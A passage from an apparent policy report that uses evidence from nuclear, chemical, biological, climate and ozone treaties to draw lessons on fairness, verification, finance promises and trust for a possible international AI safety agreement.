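Article IV rests on the assumption that suppliers can share nuclear technology without spreading nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this assumption in *Spreading Temptation* and concluded that it was wrong. The study covers more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Fuhrmann compared countries year by year to see whether those with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, after allowing for other influences such as wealth and military threats.

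Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, was associated with a higher risk of proliferation. He argues that civilian programmes give a country trained people, materials and confidence, so a bomb looks more achievable when a threat appears. The best-known example is India, which used Canadian and American supplies to make its first nuclear device.

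Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined aid from the IAEA, which Fuhrmann's study of agreements between governments does not cover. They compiled data on the agency's technical cooperation projects from the early 1970s onward and separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing, from the rest. Countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The finding is awkward for the NPT because the agency that inspects for weapons programmes also supplied this aid, but it is reassuring about aid for medicine and farming, which has little to do with making bomb material.

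Neither study can fully rule out reverse causation, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first. Very few countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the result. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann's article a year later in *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's own research suggests that the danger is narrower and comes from help with weapon design, bomb material or the plants that make it.

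Other scholars think peaceful nuclear cooperation can hold back a weapons programme. Hymans (2011) argues that it may seriously hamper one in a developing country. In Yugoslavia under Tito, contact with foreign laboratories gave scientists a chance to pursue other research or leave. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. These programmes build technical skill, but they also attract scrutiny and make countries more vulnerable to sanctions, since the reactors often need foreign fuel.

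These findings can be reconciled. If, for illustration, 2% of countries without civilian help started a weapons programme and help doubled the risk, 4% of countries with help would start one. Help can therefore raise the risk substantially and still rarely lead to a bomb.

The studies also compare only countries that received more help with countries that received less, under a treaty that promised help to all. They don't examine what would have happened if the NPT had offered none, which matters for treaty design because some countries might have stayed out and admitted no inspectors. Overall, the evidence supports sharing the uses of a dangerous technology freely while being much more careful with the equipment and skills that produce the dangerous part.

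### Treaties with one rule for everyone

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Neither has a privileged class of members, yet both produced North–South disputes similar to those over the NPT.

| | NPT | Chemical convention | Biological convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 191 | 193 | Almost 190 |
| Who may keep the weapon | Five states | Nobody | Nobody |
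| Inspections | Required only of non-nuclear states | Any member with relevant sites | None |
| Promise to share technology | Article IV | Article XI | Article X |
| Supplier club | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Australia Group |

The chemical convention shows what equal duties can achieve. It required all members to destroy their stockpiles by a fixed date under international inspection. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of 2012 but continued destroying their weapons, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons that any member had declared. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, often in rich countries, where much of the industry is. Article VI of the NPT does not require members to destroy their stockpiles, set a deadline for disarmament or provide for inspections.

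Equality alone does not explain the success of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons had limited military value to states that already had nuclear ones, so the great powers could accept an equal ban with little loss of security. Equal rules also did not stop all cheating, as Syria used sarin and chlorine on its own people after joining in 2013.

The convention's promise to share technology also caused a dispute. Fifteen Western and allied governments had set up the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made from ingredients it had bought largely from Western companies. The group's members coordinate export licences for chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could help make weapons. Article XI of the chemical convention says the convention's members should not keep restrictions on one another that are incompatible with it and hamper peaceful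 trade. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others concluded that the Australia Group should disband.

In August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the convention, the group helped to reassure developing countries by promising to review its controls, with the aim of removing them for convention members in full compliance. More than three decades later the group still exists, with 42 countries and the EU as members. Its defenders say that it licenses trade and seldom blocks it, and that the promise covered only countries in full compliance, which nobody can guarantee. Syria's conduct supports their argument. But a government that joined the convention in the 1990s expecting the controls to end could reasonably feel deceived. The promise would have been much more credible if it had listed the conditions for lifting the controls and let someone other than the exporters judge compliance. India settled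 its complaint by joining the group in 2018.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then built a huge secret biological weapons programme. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. Throughout the talks, several developing countries tried to use the protocol to loosen export controls and give force to Article X, while Western governments defended the Australia Group. The dispute took a lot of time and remained unsettled.

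Distrust over technology made the protocol harder to finish, but the United States, a rich country with a large biotechnology industry, stopped it by rejecting the draft in July 2001. The main reason was that American officials thought the protocol would expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. They also worried that it could weaken export controls.

An unequal treaty can also discourage countries from joining an equal one. Egypt has long refused to join the chemical convention while Israel remains outside the NPT. Egypt objects to giving up one kind of weapon while its neighbour keeps another, not to the chemical rules, which would bind both countries in the same way.

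### What carries over to AI

The record suggests that most developing countries would join an unequal AI safety agreement if it made them safer and they had to give up little. It also suggests that they would keep resenting the inequality, and that this would lead to disputes later, when members needed to strengthen the rules. Such disputes would do more damage to an AI agreement than to the NPT, because AI rules must keep pace with a fast-moving technology.

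The most useful lesson is to give the leading states duties that have deadlines and that inspectors can verify. An AI version of Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might commit the United States and China to "pursue" safe development and wider access. A version modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would require both countries to open their largest data centres to inspectors by a set date, before Kenya or Brazil had to register smaller ones.

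Renewal dates are a harder choice. A permanent AI safety agreement would take away developing countries' leverage, as the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995, but an agreement that lapsed during a crisis might be worse. One compromise would be to keep the safety limits in force automatically but let the leading AI countries' special privileges, such as exemptions for existing models or a veto over amendments, expire unless the other members voted to renew them.

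Supplier clubs will probably form around AI chips regardless of any treaty. The 2008 exemption for India suggests that suppliers should set the conditions for access in advance and apply them to friendly countries too. The US licence exemption for American-owned data centres fails to do this. Nuclear history also gives some support for treating access to AI for clinics and schools separately from help with training the most dangerous models.

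The nuclear analogy is weakest on what a country loses by giving up the technology. Japan and Germany became rich without nuclear weapons. But a country that gave up training frontier AI might lose a large industry and depend on foreigners for a tool its whole economy used. Governments that signed the NPT without much regret could reasonably refuse a similar bargain on AI.

Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI model can help a hospital fix its software or help a criminal break into it. A treaty right to "peaceful AI", modelled on Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would therefore cover almost everything that a safety agreement might limit.

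Governments built the nuclear arsenals, but private companies train frontier AI models. A state that signs an AI safety agreement is promising to control firms that may know far more about the technology than its regulators do. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for this than the NPT, because its inspectors already enter private plants, under rules that protect trade secrets.

The most serious difference between AI and nuclear material is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors can account for uranium by weight and could count AI chips similarly, but they could not count the copies of a published or stolen model. AI is more like biology in this respect, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not agreed in half a century on how to inspect for that.

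## What do the climate and ozone negotiations show about promises and fairness?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives privileges to its strongest members. The main climate and ozone treaties instead give rich countries heavier duties and require them to help poor countries pay. Almost every country joined both. Members of the ozone treaty have nearly eliminated the chemicals it covers, but greenhouse gas emissions have risen by about half since 1990.

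### From fixed lists to self-set pledges

Differentiated obligations are duties that vary with a state's responsibility or means. Climate law uses the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", from the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Every country has some duty to protect the atmosphere because all countries share it. But the countries that industrialised early should act first, because they produced most past emissions and can best afford to.

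The convention put this into practice by listing which countries had which obligations. Industrialised countries, including those of the former Soviet bloc, had to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels. Of these, 23 developed countries and what is now the EU also had to contribute to climate finance, as Fortune (2024) explains. Under Article 4, how far developing countries carry out their own commitments "will depend" on whether the rich ones deliver money and technology. At least on paper, rich states had to keep their side of this bargain first, whereas in the nuclear bargain non-nuclear states had to go first.

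The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made the division much sharper. It bound 37 industrialised countries and the EU to cut emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012, but set no limits for developing countries. Countries did not move automatically from one list to the other as they grew richer. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar had no limits, and neither did China, which became the largest emitter around 2006. All four still appear as developing countries in the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024*.

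American politicians refused to accept this. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also setting new limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy. President Clinton signed Kyoto but never asked the Senate to approve it. President Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India.

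It's hard to say how much Kyoto's exemption for developing countries mattered. The Senate's second condition was about cost, and a senator from a coal state could point to China without having to defend cheap coal. Indian officials had used disarmament in a similar way in 1968. But the exemption at least made opposition to Kyoto much easier to defend, and it became a bigger problem as China's emissions grew.

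The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the fixed limits with pledges that each country sets for itself and renews every five years. Countries must submit a pledge but don't have to achieve it. Rich countries should still take the lead on cuts and must still provide finance, which other countries may contribute voluntarily. The OECD notes that the agreement doesn't define which countries are developed or developing.

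The Paris Agreement brought in both the United States and China, but its pledges are too weak in total to meet its temperature goals. The United States left in 2020 and again in January 2026. Paris set no binding limits that exempted China, as Kyoto had, so American objections to climate treaties evidently went well beyond that exemption. An AI agreement whose duties grow as a country approaches the frontier would avoid Kyoto's fixed lists of countries but would not necessarily keep the United States in.

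### How Copenhagen went wrong

In December 2009, governments met in Copenhagen to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol's first round of emissions limits. The Danish hosts had prepared a draft with a small group of countries, and on the second day the *Guardian* published a leaked copy. Many developing countries saw it as a plan to drop Kyoto and give them new duties. The Danes called it a working paper, but most delegations had never seen it and had spent two years negotiating other texts.

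When those official talks stalled, leaders and ministers from fewer than 30 countries tried to write a shorter text in a side room. The group included developing countries such as Ethiopia, Bangladesh, the Maldives and Grenada, as well as Sudan, which chaired the G77. But on the last evening President Obama settled the remaining points with only the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. EU leaders were not at that meeting, although the EU was supposed to provide much of the money. Obama announced the deal to reporters and flew home before most delegations had read it.

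The Danish prime minister presented the Copenhagen Accord to the full conference at about three in the morning and gave delegates an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected, some of them furiously. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so these few countries were able to block its adoption, and the conference only "took note" of the accord.

A year later, in Cancún, the Mexican hosts consulted openly and promised there would be no secret text. The conference adopted most of the same content, including the 2°C limit on warming, the pledges countries set for themselves and the promise of money. Only Bolivia objected. Since most of the content was the same, the comparison suggests that the way the Copenhagen Accord was written delayed agreement by a year and lost a lot of goodwill.

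A better process would not have produced a binding treaty in 2009, because the US Senate had not passed a climate law and China would accept neither binding limits nor intrusive checks. The text of the Copenhagen Accord was weak because the large emitters wanted it weak. The secrecy gave small countries a reason to reject even that weak text. If Washington and Beijing ever bring their "joint guardrails" on AI to the UN, small countries could reject them too.

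### The promise of $100 billion a year

In Copenhagen, rich countries promised to "mobilise" $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Governments later extended the goal to 2025. The promise set no share for any country and allowed private as well as public money, and there was no agreement on how to count loans.

The OECD has kept the official count of climate finance since 2015, at the request of donor countries. According to OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024), the total reached only $83.3 billion in 2020 and first passed $100 billion in 2022. A week before the 2021 climate summit, the British hosts published a "delivery plan" that conceded the delay, according to Carbon Brief's *Why climate finance flows are falling short of $100bn pledge*. OECD's *Developed countries exceed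 USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. The anti-poverty charity Oxfam has made its own estimates for some of these years.

| Year | OECD's count | Oxfam's estimate of the real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $21–24.5 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | (no separate figure) |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $28–35 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | (no separate figure) |
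| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $33–45 billion |

By the OECD's count, rich countries fell about $27 billion short in 2020 and 2021, then exceeded the goal by a total of about $85 billion over the next three years. They had more than made up the missing money by the end of 2024, but they don't seem to have regained the lost trust. Axios' *Industrialized countries meet $100B climate finance pledge, two years late* (2024) describes the delay as causing resentment and doubts about future promises, and Climate Home News' *Rich nations meet $100bn climate finance goal* describes it as fuelling distrust in the UN talks. These are reporters' judgments rather than measurements, but diplomats from developing countries have made the same complaint for years.

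Oxfam's lower figures come mainly from how it treats loans. Its *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by about $100 billion* finds that $69 billion of the $106 billion in public finance for 2024 was loans. If France lends Kenya $100 million for a wind farm, the OECD counts $100 million. Oxfam counts only the part that amounts to a gift, such as the value of a lower interest rate. If the loan is on market terms, that part is close to zero. Oxfam also discounts projects that have less to do with climate than donors claim. A Brookings commentary, *Why everyone exaggerates "climate finance"*, separately objects that most of the money is not additional.

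Both counts are defensible because they measure different things. The OECD measures how much money moved, including loans and private investment, which the promise allowed, while Oxfam measures what rich countries gave up. Oxfam's estimate may understate what some borrowers gain, since a country that would pay 12% interest on the open market is much better off with a loan at 5%, even if the lender loses nothing. About three-quarters of the bilateral loans had better terms than the market offered, according to Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026).

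But a Kenyan finance minister who heard "$100 billion" in 2009 probably did not imagine repaying most of it.

The make-up of the recent growth supports the sceptics. Between 2023 and 2024, direct public finance from rich governments fell from $50.2 billion to $43.9 billion, but the total rose because private investment and development bank finance grew by more. Private investors mostly go where they expect a profit, seldom in the poorest countries. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7% of the total and less than in 2022.

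Rich countries were late in meeting the promise, and they had never agreed with the recipients on what would count toward it. The lack of agreement probably did more lasting damage, because even a government that now exceeds the target can't prove to the recipients that it has kept its word. A pledge of AI help worth a set amount would have the same problem if donors could count credits for their own companies' cloud services at list price.

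### The $300 billion goal

Governments negotiated a replacement finance goal at COP29, the 2024 conference of the parties to the climate convention, held in Baku. Poorer countries wanted at least $1 trillion a year, mostly as grants, and India proposed $600 billion in grants. Rich countries offered $250 billion, according to Climate Home News' *India fires warning shot with rejection of finance deal at COP29* (2024), and a group of the least developed countries walked out of a meeting to protest one draft.

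The final decision, published by the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2024), sets a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". It also calls on "all actors" to raise at least $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources, but nobody in particular is responsible for that amount. The $300 billion again includes private money and loans, and the decision does not specify how much should be grants.

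India's delegate, Chandni Raina, called the amount a "paltry sum" and objected that the chair had declared the goal adopted before India could speak. Outlook Business' *Furious India Rejects 'Unfair', 'Stage-Managed' Climate Finance Deal* reports that she said the process reflected a lack of trust in the UN system. India considered the goal incompatible with common but differentiated responsibilities, according to National Herald's *COP29*. Cuba, Nigeria, Malawi and Bolivia also complained.

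Rich governments presented the $300 billion goal as a tripling of the old one. *Why the $300bn climate-finance goal is even less ambitious than it seems* (Gabbatiss, 2024) reports analysts' view that developed countries could reach it with almost no budget increases beyond those they had already committed to. Getting from $136.7 billion in 2024 to $300 billion in 2035 takes growth of about 7% a year, which is slower than the OECD's total grew between 2016 and 2024, at about 11% a year.

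Rich countries had their own argument about fairness, which was that China and the Gulf states should pay too. China's emissions have now caused more warming than the EU's, according to Carbon Brief figures that the Center for Global Development cites. India opposed any change to the list of payers, and the final text only "encourages" developing countries to contribute. Whatever they do contribute can count towards the $300 billion target, so a Chinese payment would mostly make the target easier for rich countries such as Germany to meet. The Center warns that this rule may discourage developing countries from giving more or reporting what they give.

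Delivery now looks doubtful. Most multi-year pledges expired in 2025, and only five countries have made new ones, including just one large donor, the United Kingdom. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculates that the new public pledges total $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. This total is not a forecast of spending, because Germany, France and Japan have yet to announce their plans and development banks will continue to lend. But the United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and nobody expects a pledge from it. Public pledges had shrunk two years after the promise, so developing countries had good reason to arrive at the next summit suspicious.

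### Why COP31 ended without a pact

COP31, the longest UN climate summit ever, ran from 9 to 22 November 2026 in Antalya, Turkey, and ended without an overarching agreement. The conference president, Murat Kurum, told delegates that there was "no agreement on this text" (Xinhua, *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal*, 2026). Countries did adopt many narrower decisions, including some on support after climate disasters and on helping workers through the energy transition, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes these outcomes as fairly limited or procedural.

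The draft, called the Antalya Pact, repeated the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and aimed for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. It did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels (Das, *COP31 ends with no major deal*, 2026). That omission was the immediate cause of the collapse. The EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft in the final hours. The EU said it did so because the text did not reflect climate science or the role of fossil fuels (The Brussels Times, *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels*, 2026).

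Many developing countries were unhappy that the draft pact had no clear language on increasing finance and that governments could not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. However, many of these countries told the closing session that they would accept the pact, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Their article relies partly on unnamed sources and was written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. Such a group is unlikely to play down anger over finance, so the report that these countries would accept the pact is fairly credible.

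Developing countries were also divided among themselves. Al-Monitor's *COP31 climate talks see no consensus as EU, others reject deal* (2026) reports that Vanuatu called the silence on fossil fuels "unacceptable", while Iraq objected to new language that it thought departed from the Paris Agreement. Chatterjee and Kung say that the EU claimed support from 130 countries for a reference to a fossil fuel roadmap, and that negotiating groups with more than 100 members opposed it. Fewer than 200 countries take part, so at least one side must have counted governments it could not speak for.

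Finance may still have contributed indirectly. The Philippine delegation said that "a target without means is a promise without a pathway". A government that doubts the money will come has less reason to accept wording that could discourage investment in its gas fields. This is plausible for Mozambique or Senegal, but much less so for Saudi Arabia, which would want to sell oil however much money the EU offered.

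Suspicion about process returned as well. Chatterjee and Kung report that several developing-country groups were not consulted for two days near the end of the conference, and began to suspect that the hosts were talking only to rich countries. Antalya is still better evidence of a clash over fossil fuels than of a breakdown in trust, because no secret text appeared and the largest of those that refused was the EU, which is rich and well represented.

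### The EU's carbon border charge

Some developing countries at Antalya also complained about the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. European factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The mechanism charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity a matching price, starting with goods imported in 2026.

If the carbon price is €80 per tonne and an Indian mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, its European customer would eventually pay a charge of €160 per tonne of steel, against €40 for steel from a cleaner plant that emits half a tonne. The charge will be much smaller at first because European producers still get many of their permits free, and the EU is phasing it in as it withdraws those permits. Both changes are due to finish in 2034.

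Critics call the charge protectionist for several reasons. It raises the price of foreign goods in industries where European companies are struggling to compete. A small exporter that can't document its emissions must accept a default figure, which officials deliberately set high. The EU also plans to keep the revenue instead of spending it on cleaner factories in the countries that pay. India also faces the same price per tonne as the United States, although the average Indian emits far less, which seems to contradict differentiated responsibilities. Raina was probably thinking of the charge when she complained in Baku about measures that make the transition harder for developing countries. A year later, criticism of such unilateral measures made trade a key topic, according to Wuppertal Institut's *COP30 Report*.

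The EU answers that it treats foreign and domestic producers alike. Without the charge, a company could avoid the carbon price by moving its steelworks abroad, and emissions would not fall. The EU also deducts any carbon price the exporter has already paid at home. If India taxed its own steelmakers' emissions at the European rate, the Indian treasury would collect the money instead of the EU.

That is a good answer to the charge that Europe simply wants to shield its steel industry, but it is weaker on differentiated duties because it treats two companies equally while ignoring the difference between their countries. The climate convention itself warns against "a disguised restriction on international trade". The WTO's shrimp ruling is also a problem for the EU, because the United States lost that case partly for insisting on its own method, and the EU gives credit for a carbon price but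 not for regulations that cut emissions just as much. The EU could remove much of the suspicion by returning to poor countries the revenue it collects from them, which would do little harm to the climate aim.

### How the ozone treaty shared the burden

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments later extended the treaty to other chemicals. It now has 198 members, including every UN member state.

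The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals a ten-year delay before their duties began. Rich countries stopped making and using CFCs for most purposes by 1996, and developing ones by 2010. Unlike Kyoto's exemption, the delay let everyone know from the start when each developing country would have to act. The country categories have also become more flexible. Under a 2016 amendment on HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India, Pakistan and several hot Gulf states have until 2028.

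China and India were not satisfied with delay alone and stayed out in 1987. Both wanted to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. For example, if a refrigerator factory must spend $500,000 on new equipment that will save it $100,000 in running costs, the fund might pay $400,000. Donors set the first three-year budget at $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

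A committee of 14 countries runs the fund, with seven seats for developing countries and seven for the rest. If they can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a project on the other. AI bodies could copy this rule fairly easily.

| | Ozone fund | $100 billion climate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Each donor's share | Fixed by a UN scale | Never agreed |
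| What counts | Extra costs, on agreed guidelines | Disputed |
| Usual form | Grants | Mostly loans |
| Who approves spending | Equal numbers of donor and recipient states | Mostly donors and development banks |

Developing countries also had some protection if the money failed to arrive. A country that could not comply for that reason could notify the secretariat, and members would not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met and considered the case.

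Besides offering help, the treaty penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. A country outside the treaty could therefore lose its suppliers and customers. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, had a strong reason to join, whatever it thought of the fund.

Rich countries have paid roughly $5 billion into the ozone fund since 1991, less than 4% of the climate finance that the OECD counted for 2024 alone. They agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026. Countries have cut their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by nearly 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

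Compliance was good but not perfect. Russia and several other former Soviet states missed their deadlines in the 1990s and got extra time and money. A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years after production should have ended. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had earlier paid to close CFC plants. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Money and equal seats had not prevented the cheating, but air samples exposed it, which they could not do for a secret AI training run.

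### Was it fairness or cheap substitutes?

The ozone problem was much easier to solve than climate change. Roughly 20 companies made nearly all CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, had about a quarter of the market and expected to sell the replacements. Some electronics manufacturers saved money when they found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs. Countries could give up the chemicals and still have refrigerators, but in the 1990s those that relied on coal had no cheap replacement for generating electricity.

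The leading power, the United States, also had good reason to act alone on ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them more than $1 trillion in avoided cancers and other benefits, even if no other country took part. No comparable estimate persuaded the Senate to accept the Kyoto Protocol.

These advantages explain why rich countries moved quickly and why the fund could be so small, but not why developing countries joined when they did. In 1987 the treaty already included a ten-year delay and trade limits, and producers were working on substitutes, yet China and India refused to join. They joined within two years of the agreement on the fund. The trade limits were also starting to take effect and substitutes were improving, so the fund doesn't fully explain their decision. But both governments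 had demanded help with the costs, and donors had set aside money specifically for their entry.

Kyoto is the best evidence that fairness to poor countries is not enough by itself. It was even more lenient to them than the ozone treaty, and they joined readily, but emissions kept rising. My guess is that rich countries, which used about 80% of CFCs, eliminated theirs first mainly because substitutes were cheap and there were few producers, while the fund mattered most for stopping poor countries' use from growing.

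That "my guess" is only a rough division, since no study could rerun history without the fund.

Cheaper technology is now having some of the same effect on climate policy. Around 80 countries at COP31 signed up to the 35% electricity target outside the formal negotiations, even though the pact containing it failed. Solar panels and batteries have become cheap enough for many governments to want them without a treaty.

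Frontier AI has even fewer producers than CFCs did, which should make a limit easier to enforce, but it is harder to replace. A Kenyan company that could no longer get CFCs could buy a different refrigerant, while no other product yet on sale can do the work of a frontier model. The closest substitute is reliable access to models that have already passed safety tests, and most developing countries depend on suppliers in the United States or China for that access.

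## Is distrust the real obstacle, or do interests differ?

A country that depends on foreign suppliers for AI has good reason to ask whether they will keep their promises. But it might refuse an AI safety agreement even if it trusted them. The EU rejected the Antalya climate pact because it disliked the text, not because it expected other parties to break it. If negotiators mistake a conflict of interests for distrust, they will spend years on reassurance that doesn't resolve the conflict.

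### Four reasons to stay out

Suppose Kenya declines to join an agreement to register its AI chips in return for access to tested models. It may doubt that it would ever get the access. It may expect to lose even with access, perhaps because registration would put off investors. It may think the terms unfair, for example because they exempt American data centres. Or its ministry may have too few people to study the draft, attend the talks and file the reports. The changes that would lead Kenya to join depend on which explanation is right.

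| Why the state stays out | What should change its mind | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| It doubts the promises | Help in advance, penalties for default | A larger promise |
| It would lose anyway | Better terms, or a cost for staying out | Reassurance |
| It thinks the deal unfair | Equal duties or a vote, even with no extra money | Reassurance about unequal terms |
| It lacks staff | Paid experts, simpler forms, more time | Concessions on the text |

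The explanations also predict different patterns across countries. If interests are the problem, the countries with the most to lose should refuse, whether rich or poor, as the United States did over Kyoto and Iraq did over the Antalya text. A state that is short of staff should struggle even with treaties it supports. More than a third of the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not passed full implementing laws 20 years after it took effect, although hardly any of them wanted chemical weapons.

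Some complaints that sound like distrust are about fairness or differing interests. Pakistan is expressing distrust when it suspects that a safety rule hides a commercial motive, as is a poor state that expects promised training never to arrive. But when Barbados objects that it had no part in writing the rules, its complaint is about fairness. A government that would rather spend its money on crop warnings than on frontier risks has different interests, and it could hold that view even if it fully trusted rich states.

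### A small model of joining

Suppose that joining is worth 10 to Kenya if the other members keep their promises and −5 if they break them, and that staying out is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that they keep them, the average value of joining is

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

This is above zero when *p* is more than one third, so Kenya should join if it thinks the chance of delivery is higher than that.

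Now suppose Kenya receives 3 of the 10 on the day it joins, and nobody can take it back. A kept promise is still worth 10 in total, but a broken one leaves Kenya 2 worse off. The average value becomes 12*p* − 2, so Kenya should join if *p* is above one sixth. That is half as much trust as it needed before, although the donors have promised the same total.

If joining an agreement would leave Kenya worse off than staying out, even when everyone keeps their word, Kenya would be right to refuse however much it trusted its partners.

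| Deal | Promises kept | Promises broken | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −5 | 33% |
| 3 paid in advance | 10 | −2 | 17% |
| Small gain | 1 | −5 | 83% |
| Loss either way | −1 | −5 | No amount is enough |

The small-gain deal shows why distrust and interests are hard to separate in practice. Kenya's diplomats could truthfully say that they stayed out because they were only 60% sure the promises would be kept. But with the same 60% confidence, they would gladly have accepted the original deal. Either better terms or more trust would solve the problem, because the worse a deal is, the more trust a country needs to accept it.

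The model can account for a shortage of staff by lowering both payoffs. If taking part used officials' time worth 2, the payoffs would fall to 8 and −7, and Kenya would need to be about 47% sure. Second-class membership might have a similar effect on a government that felt humiliated by it, though that effect is much harder to quantify.

The model assumes that a country loses nothing by refusing to join, which is often untrue. If members cut off chips to outsiders, so that staying out is also worth −5, Kenya should join as long as there is any chance of delivery. The MIRI draft would put this kind of pressure on outsiders, and the ozone treaty's trade limits did so more mildly. Near-universal membership, such as the NPT's, is therefore weak evidence of how much members trust one another.

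### How could a state show that it means it?

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) examines how a state can persuade others that it is trustworthy. In Kydd's later definition, a state trusts another if it believes the other would rather return its cooperation than take advantage of it (quoted in Wheeler 2008). Speeches do little to create that belief, because an untrustworthy government can make them too. A costly signal is an act that a trustworthy state would be willing to take and an untrustworthy one mostly would not. Kydd's main result is that such signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

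A donor can signal sincerity by paying into a fund in advance. Suppose a Kenyan official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the donor is sincere. If 90% of sincere donors would pay in advance, but only 30% of insincere ones would, the payment should raise the official's estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. Paying in advance also lowers the level of trust Kenya needs, to 17%.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. A computer paired players at random and made each one either benign or hostile. Benign players earned most when both sides cooperated, while hostile players earned most when they betrayed a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds.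 They played two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second.

Cooperation in the first round was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated at the lowest stakes were benign, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. But benign players were much less willing to cooperate at the highest stakes. Pairs of benign players were therefore most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

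Benign pairs failed to cooperate far more often than predicted by Kydd's theory that well-chosen signals should overcome any amount of initial mistrust. When the odds of a benign partner were only a third, these pairs failed 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes.

Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, argues that observers who see a conflict should become more convinced that the states involved are untrustworthy. By the same reasoning, if talks on an AI safety agreement collapsed, people should suspect that some of the governments never wanted to cooperate. The experiment weakens that inference, because players with nothing to gain from betrayal also often failed to cooperate when they began with little trust.

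Students playing for a few dollars at most are poor substitutes for foreign ministries, though. They could not talk to each other, and they had a new partner each time. They were also equals, whereas a broken American promise could hurt Kenya much more than a broken Kenyan promise could hurt the United States. The result about moderate stakes seems the most likely to apply to governments. China's 5,000 training places cost it so little that even an insincere government might offer them. Giving every government the weights of a frontier model would be a big enough sacrifice to be convincing, but no responsible state would do it.

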